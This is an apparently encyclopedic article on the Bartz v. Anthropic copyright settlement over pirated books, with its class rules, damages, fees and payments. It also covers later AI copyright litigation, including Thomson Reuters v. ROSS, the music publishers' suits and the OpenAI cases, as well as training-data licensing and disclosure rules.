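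Class membership depended on owning the right to copy a book. An author who gives a publisher that right in return for royalties is still legally a "beneficial owner", so for many books both the author and the publisher belonged to the class. Bartz and Johnson did not qualify personally because their companies held the rights to their books. Those companies represented the class alongside Graeber.

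Alsup refused to certify a Books3 class or a class for the purchased and scanned books. Books3 came with file names but only some of the other information needed to identify its contents. The copyright owners of the scanned books had few claims left, because he had already ruled that both the scanning and the training were fair use.

Anthropic then asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to review the class certification before trial. Federal Rule 23(f) allows such a request, but the appeals court can decline it. Both sides had filed all their arguments, but the court had not ruled when the parties signed a settlement term sheet in August 2025.

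### Seven million files, 482,460 works

The settlement covers 482,460 works, about seven per cent of the number of files Anthropic pirated. Some of the difference is because Anthropic often had several copies of a book, but the class rules excluded far more files. A book had to be in LibGen or PiLiMi, so a copy in Books3 alone did not count. It also needed an ISBN or an ASIN. Its owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Registration within five years let the lawyers use the certificate as evidence of ownership, and meeting the other deadline made the owner eligible for statutory damages.

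Registration is routine for large American publishers but not for everyone else, so the rule left out many foreign and self-published books, along with authors whose publishers had failed to register their work. Eight Italian publishers, among them Garzanti and Longanesi, later asked the court to expand the Works List. The court refused, but owners of works not on the list keep whatever claims they had.

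Multiplying the number of works by the sums in the Copyright Act gives the range of what Anthropic might have had to pay.

| Award per work | What it represents | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Normal minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | The settlement, before costs | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum if the infringement was not wilful | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum if it was wilful | $72.4 billion |

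Anthropic therefore paid about four times the normal minimum and two per cent of the maximum. If a jury had awarded the minimum, the company would have paid over $1.1 billion less. But Mann had known that the collections were pirated, which is good evidence of wilfulness, and an average award of $10,000 a work would have come to $4.8 billion. The authors also had reasons to settle. Anthropic could have appealed against the class certification, the ruling on piracy and the size of any award, and courts have questioned whether enormous statutory damages for a large class are constitutional.

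### Alsup's doubts about the deal

The parties announced the settlement on 5 September 2025, and three days later Alsup declined to approve it. The lawyers had not finished the list of works, the claim form or the plan for notifying owners, and he wanted to know how authors and publishers with claims to the same book would resolve their disputes. He also got the plaintiffs' lawyers to commit to taking their fees as money reached class members, rather than as Anthropic paid it into the fund.

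The lawyers supplied the missing documents, and Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September. In an opinion on 17 October, he wrote that the plaintiffs had "a strong case on the downloading" but could still lose, which would leave the class with nothing. He compared the deal with the settlement Google had proposed over its book scanning, which a New York judge rejected in 2011 because it released claims about future conduct. Google's settlement offered at most about a tenth of what Anthropic was paying per book. Alsup also added a sentence to the class definition to make clear that it included only works on the Works List.

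### Final approval and the lawyers' fees

After Alsup took inactive status at the end of 2025, the case passed to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín. She approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By 16 April, owners had filed claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3 per cent of the list. She cited another court that had called an 86 per cent claims rate "magnitudes above the average". Owners of only 1,802 works had opted out by the deadline. Justin Nelson, the authors' lawyer, called the settlement the largest known copyright recovery in history, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

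The judge received 54 objections and comments and overruled every objection. Many authors said the payment was too small, given that the law allowed up to $150,000 a work. She replied that they had not weighed the risk of losing at trial or on appeal. Others wanted Anthropic to delete its models, name its sources or set up a licensing scheme, which she said went beyond what this settlement could provide. One asked her to force the parties to go to trial. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, reported for NPR that some authors considered about $3,100 a title small compensation for the continuing threat from generative AI.

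She was much less accommodating about the lawyers' fees. They first asked for $300 million, a fifth of the fund, then lowered the request to $187.5 million. She calculated that the lower figure was almost seven times what they would have charged by the hour, and called it a windfall. She awarded $101,561,111, or 3.75 times those hourly charges. That is still nearly $3,000 for each hour they had worked or expected to work. She withheld a tenth of the award until they account for the payments to the class. She also awarded the three class representatives $15,000 each, instead of the $50,000 each had requested.

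Fees, expenses and the reserve for running the settlement total about $122 million. Deducting them would leave about $2,855 for each work on the list if every work were claimed. Because the unclaimed works' share goes to the owners who did claim, the average payment is about $3,130 per claimed work, slightly more than the per-work figure before deductions.

### What the authors gave up

In return for the money, class members gave up their claims over what Alsup called "past AI inputs", meaning the pirating and copying of their listed works, and training on them, before 25 August 2025. Alsup had certified only a piracy claim, and the settlement is often described as paying only for piracy, but class members also gave up any chance to appeal against his ruling on training. They can still sue over anything Claude produces, including past output, and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25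 August 2025. Anthropic bought no licence to use their books in future.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, once it no longer has a legal duty to preserve them. It does not have to destroy any models.

In the agreement, Anthropic stated that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. Its spokesperson told Tom's Guide much the same thing less formally, and both statements are compatible with Alsup's findings. He cited evidence that Anthropic had trained on at least two parts of LibGen and four of PiLiMi, but did not say that the resulting models were ever released commercially. No court has tested Anthropic's statement. The company had resisted telling the authors what it copied for other purposes, and in April 2025 it took back a spreadsheet showing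 which data had gone into which models. Neither the statement nor the spokesperson's denial covers Books3, parts of which Anthropic has admitted using to train certain Claude models. The Associated Press described the settlement as payment for training Claude on pirated books, but the record does not establish that. The class was paid for books from LibGen and PiLiMi, and if Anthropic's statement is true, no commercially released Claude model was trained on either collection.

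### Payments and appeals

The first payments went out slightly late, in the week of 23 November. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) gave a target of 15 November, under an update that the court had approved in September. In October the parties moved the date to the week of 23 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026). Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026) put the first instalment at $2,203.56 a work and relayed a report in The Verge that the novelist Courtney Milan had received hers. On 7 December the publisher Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list, announced that it had received a first payment of £7.2 million (EconoTimes, *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement*, 2026).

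The instalment was about 70 per cent of the full amount because Anthropic still owed the fund $450 million. The company's stock market listing on 19 November made that debt due early. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) says the money was due within 30 days of the listing, which puts the deadline at about 19 December.

Not everyone with a valid claim has been paid. For most books other than educational ones, the author and the publisher each get half unless they agree on another split or their contract sets one. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, works still in dispute must wait for a later round. If the claimants cannot agree, a court-appointed special master decides, and that decision cannot be appealed. Many disputes concern old books that the publisher no longer prints but still claims a share of the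 money for. In September the Authors Guild (2026) asked publishers to give up those claims and to compensate authors whose books were left off the list because the publisher had not registered them. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes Dungeons & Dragons, owned about 400 of the listed works outright and could have kept all the money, but Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026) reports that the company is giving its share to the writers.

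Objectors normally have 30 days to appeal a judgment like the one Martínez-Olguín entered in July. Class settlements usually pay out only after appeals end or the deadline to appeal passes, so the November payments suggest that no appeal was delaying the settlement. The settlement also ended the lawsuit, so neither Anthropic nor the class is likely to ask an appeals court to review Alsup's June 2025 ruling.

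## Responses, later rulings and new lawsuits, June 2025 to December 2026

The Authors Guild responded to Alsup's order in *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, saying it was "relieved" that he had recognised "massive, criminal-level, unexcused ebook piracy". It had "no doubt" that a higher court would reverse him on appeal over training and scanning. It accused him of rushing to a decision before the parties had gathered the evidence of harm to authors. It also pointed out that authors sell print, electronic and audio rights separately, so a company that turns a paper book into a digital one takes something they normally charge for.

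The Guild's complaint that Alsup insisted on an early ruling is only half right, because Anthropic had asked for one and Alsup assumed in the authors' favour that AI would produce a flood of competing books. The point about separate rights is harder to answer. Alsup held that authors have no right to charge more for one format than another, but the Copyright Act lets them sell the rights to each format separately.

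OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, cited only the part of the ruling that helped it. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company wrote that two federal judges had "independently confirmed what copyright law has long supported", but it did not mention that Alsup had sent Anthropic to trial over pirated books.

Commentators disagreed about whether the two San Francisco judges' rulings conflicted. The advocacy group Public Knowledge headed its analysis *Courts Agree*, while a year later PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) described the rulings as opposite. Public Knowledge was closer, since both judges found for the AI company on training. Morrison Foerster, Alsup's old law firm, was more exact in *AI trends for 2026 copyright litigation* (2026). The firm saw a consensus forming that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative,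 and "sharp disagreements" about other issues. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) warned that neither ruling broadly protects a company that acquires or keeps data unlawfully.

### Persuasive but not binding

Alsup was a trial judge, so his ruling does not bind other courts. Other judges may follow it if they find it convincing, but Chhabria, who sat in the same court, disagreed with parts of it two days later. The Ninth Circuit could have set binding precedent in an appeal of *Bartz*, but the settlement ended that possibility.

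*Kadrey* may reach an appeals court instead. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, noted at the end of July 2026 that nobody had taken an early appeal from Chhabria's fair use ruling and that a trial on other issues was still to come. The plaintiffs could appeal once the whole case is over. Contreras listed only three American fair use decisions on AI training: Alsup's, Chhabria's and *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, which did not involve generative AI and was then on appeal.

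### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against ROSS. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote the opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, for a three-judge panel. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

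Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Its editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in an opinion, and link each to the passage it comes from. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded ROSS to build a rival. Users would type a legal question in ordinary language and get relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free of copyright.

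To teach its software which passages answer which questions, ROSS hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question followed by four to six passages, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passages were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. ROSS got the benefit of how Westlaw's editors had matched headnotes to passages, as well as their wording. It converted the memos into a form that its software could read and trained the software on them.

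Bibas, the trial judge, compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the original opinions. He decided that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of the headnotes. The appeals court then had to decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether ROSS's use of them was fair.

Three months after Alsup's order, ROSS told the appeals court that its use was "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). Thomson Reuters replied that both companies used the headnotes to help researchers find the law. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters also argued that ROSS had gone to LegalEase after failing to get a licence and had harmed an emerging market for training data.

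Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that the headnotes had a "creative spark" and that ROSS had used them for "a highly similar purpose", to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS had run advertisements comparing the two products at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train its own AI search function.

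She noted that ROSS's software was not generative AI, because it returned only existing passages and created no new expression. Alsup had distinguished his case from the trial ruling for that reason, and because ROSS was building a competitor for the same purpose. Both distinctions still hold after the appeal decision, which binds only the federal courts of Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands.

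The *ROSS* ruling still weakens AI companies' argument that training is fair use when the output doesn't infringe. ROSS lost even though its product showed users court opinions and never the headnotes, so its output infringed nothing. Alsup had relied heavily on the absence of infringing output when he considered how much Anthropic had copied and what harm it did. After *ROSS*, non-infringing output may not protect a company whose product replaces the works it was trained on. That risk is greater for a company whose chatbot answers questions from the news than for one whose chatbot learned grammar from novels.

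Copyright owners and open-access advocates reacted differently to the Third Circuit's decision in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS. For the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) stated his view in the title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, which supports open access, called the decision a "disservice to fair use". It said the court had misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The objection has some force, because Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language. But the 2,243 memo questions that Bibas counted were close to the headnotes and clearly different from the opinions, so the headnotes were more than copies of what the judges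 had written.

### Song lyrics and Claude's output

Anthropic has also been defending its training before Judge Lee of the Northern District of California, the same court that heard *Bartz*. Three music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, accuse it of copying lyrics both to train Claude and in Claude's answers. *Bartz* included no claim about Claude's answers. In March 2026 the publishers asked for summary judgment over 499 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic responded in April with its own motion, arguing that training on the lyrics was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's output, as PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports.

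Lee seemed open to the defence at a hearing on 21 October. She suggested that "mash-up" lyrics from an AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute. Law360 quoted the complaint in its headline, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

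Alsup did not need such categories because nobody had alleged that Claude gave users infringing text. Lee may have to distinguish between an exact copy of a song, a blend of several songs, and an ordinary answer that contains no lyrics. She could accept everything Alsup wrote about training and still rule against Anthropic on what Claude produces.

### The cases against OpenAI and Microsoft

The largest test is in New York, where the Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023 and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to one judge, Sidney Stein. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, about 22 times as many as the Anthropic settlement covers.

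In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, with the Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs filing their motion on the 4th. By 24 November the written arguments were complete but Stein had not scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). Stein will work from a factual record that the parties have agreed on, whereas Alsup, who ruled ten months after the complaint, had to fill gaps in the facts with assumptions.

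OpenAI objected that the plaintiffs' lawyers had helped pay for a key study in the plaintiffs' evidence without disclosing the funding. The court granted OpenAI's motion, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) sorts them by side. The Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and the Hollywood writers' unions backed the plaintiffs. The American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries, Authors Alliance and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, backed OpenAI and Microsoft. EFF had already warned that a "tidal wave of copyright lawsuits" threatened legal research and scientific work. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, backed neither side.

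The Copyright Alliance (2026) told Stein that the defendants' reliance on Alsup and Chhabria was "misplaced". It argued that earlier fair use cases can be instructive but "do not dictate the outcome" of later ones, even when the technology is similar. That is legally correct, and it applies equally to *ROSS*, which the Alliance also cited.

On 1 September the Justice Department sided with OpenAI on the main question, filing a statement that told Stein that training language models on copyrighted works is fair use. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) reports that the department separated training from any infringing output, as Alsup had done. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the department calling the theory of market dilution "deeply flawed". The Copyright Office had endorsed that theory sixteen months earlier.

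The department argued partly on economic grounds, saying that requiring "paid licensing" would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage", according to Albanese (2026) in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*. Stein does not have to follow the government's view. Competition with foreign companies also does not fit easily into the four factors, which concern the work and the use someone makes of it.

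Stein must follow the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, and its precedents help both sides. Its Google Books decision favours OpenAI. But it also decided *Texaco*, in which lost licence fees counted against the copier, and *ReDigi*, the main precedent against Alsup's approval of scanning. Alsup and Chhabria, in San Francisco, could reject the licensing argument fairly quickly, but Stein will have to explain why *Texaco* does or does not apply.

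### From training to piracy

Plaintiffs' lawyers could see that the training claim in *Bartz* had lost and the piracy claim had brought in $1.5 billion. The number of lawsuits kept growing. The UBC Wiki recorded 80 American copyright cases against AI companies on 7 February 2026, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) showed 97 on 27 March. The defendants on the map include Salesforce and Bloomberg. Judge Martínez-Olguín, who took over *Bartz*, is also hearing a case against the AI chip maker Cerebras Systems. These totals do not separate piracy claims from training claims, so they are not enough to show that plaintiffs changed their approach.

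The music publishers' second suit against Anthropic concerns sheet music and songbooks, and resembles *Bartz* more than their first one does. It covers more than 20,000 songs, compared with 499 in the first suit, and the publishers value it at $3 billion, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*. That is what 20,000 works would bring at the statutory maximum of $150,000 each. The publishers also sued Dario Amodei personally. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed the claims on 4 November 2026 but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint.

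Meta is still fighting the claim that it distributed pirated books to other BitTorrent users while downloading them. Chhabria is due to hear motions in that case on 25 February 2027, according to *LLM / Copyright*, an anonymous guide to the litigation. If the authors win on distribution, Meta will owe damages for how it got the books, even though Chhabria excused the downloading itself. Publishers and authors have since brought another suit against Meta and want to hold its chief executive personally liable too.

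In New York, piracy has become part of the argument about fair use. The Copyright Alliance says that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against a defendant. It cites *NXIVM v. Ross Institute*, a 2004 Second Circuit decision that allows judges to count bad faith, although the copier in that case still won on fair use. Sag (2026) takes nearly the opposite position to Alsup in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*. He argues that getting training material from "unsavory sources" is not a separate use and matters only under the fourth factor, as possible harm to the market.

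Sag's approach is tidier than Alsup's for a company that downloads a book only to train on it, because it doesn't treat the same copying as both unlawful and part of a fair use. It works less well for Anthropic, which kept books it had decided never to train on. Those copies had no transformative purpose, and Alsup needed to treat the library separately to deal with them.

### How companies get their data

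The settlement and Anthropic's promise to destroy its LibGen and PiLiMi files clearly follow from Alsup's ruling. The other changes in how AI companies get books and other material began earlier or have other plausible causes.

By approving the format change, Alsup gave companies a lawful way to build a book collection without a licence. But Anthropic had already chosen this practice when it hired Turvey to find books in February 2024, six months before the authors sued. The practice is attractive to competitors because a second-hand book costs far less than the roughly $3,100 a work that Anthropic paid in the settlement.

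AI companies had begun licensing material before the ruling. The Copyright Alliance cites OpenAI's 2023 agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer, and Amazon's May 2025 agreement with The New York Times. Later, the picture agency Getty Images made a deal with the AI search company Perplexity, and Universal and Warner made deals with Stability AI, which makes image and music generators. In August 2026 Princeton University Press joined Cashmere, a company that licenses books for AI.

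Many of the later agreements involve music or pictures, where a model can produce something that competes directly with the original. Alsup's ruling is less reassuring to AI companies in those fields, but these companies were also being sued. Warner settled with the music generators Suno and Udio and planned joint products with them, PYMNTS reported. By March 2026 two of the three record companies suing Udio's maker had settled. In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let OpenAI's video generator, Sora, use Disney characters. That figure is not a price for training data, because the money was to go from the copyright owner to the AI company and the permission covered what Sora produces.

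The settlement did not set a licence price either, because it gave Anthropic no right to use the books in future. Sag told Stein that licensing deals made to gain access or avoid a lawsuit do not prove that a wider market exists. Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation argue in a brief, which the actor Cate Blanchett joined, that training licences are workable. Both arguments could be right, because a company can make a deal with a film studio far more easily than with everyone who has ever posted on the web.

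Since 1 January 2026, California has required AI developers to disclose the sources of their training data, when they collected it and whether it includes copyrighted works, PYMNTS reports. The European Union has published a form for disclosing training data sources under its AI Act. Lawmakers passed both laws in 2024, so neither is a response to Alsup's ruling.

Disclosure rules may still matter to cases like Bartz because they make it harder for a company to avoid knowing exactly what it copied. Alsup had refused to certify a Books3 class because there was too little information to identify its contents. A company that feared a class action might have concluded that it was safer not to know.

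In a June 2026 policy paper, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, argued that governments should regulate "outputs, not inputs". He compared training on publicly available web data to an art student walking through a gallery. This is close to Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write, but the art student has entered the gallery lawfully, and Walker did not extend the comparison to pirated books.
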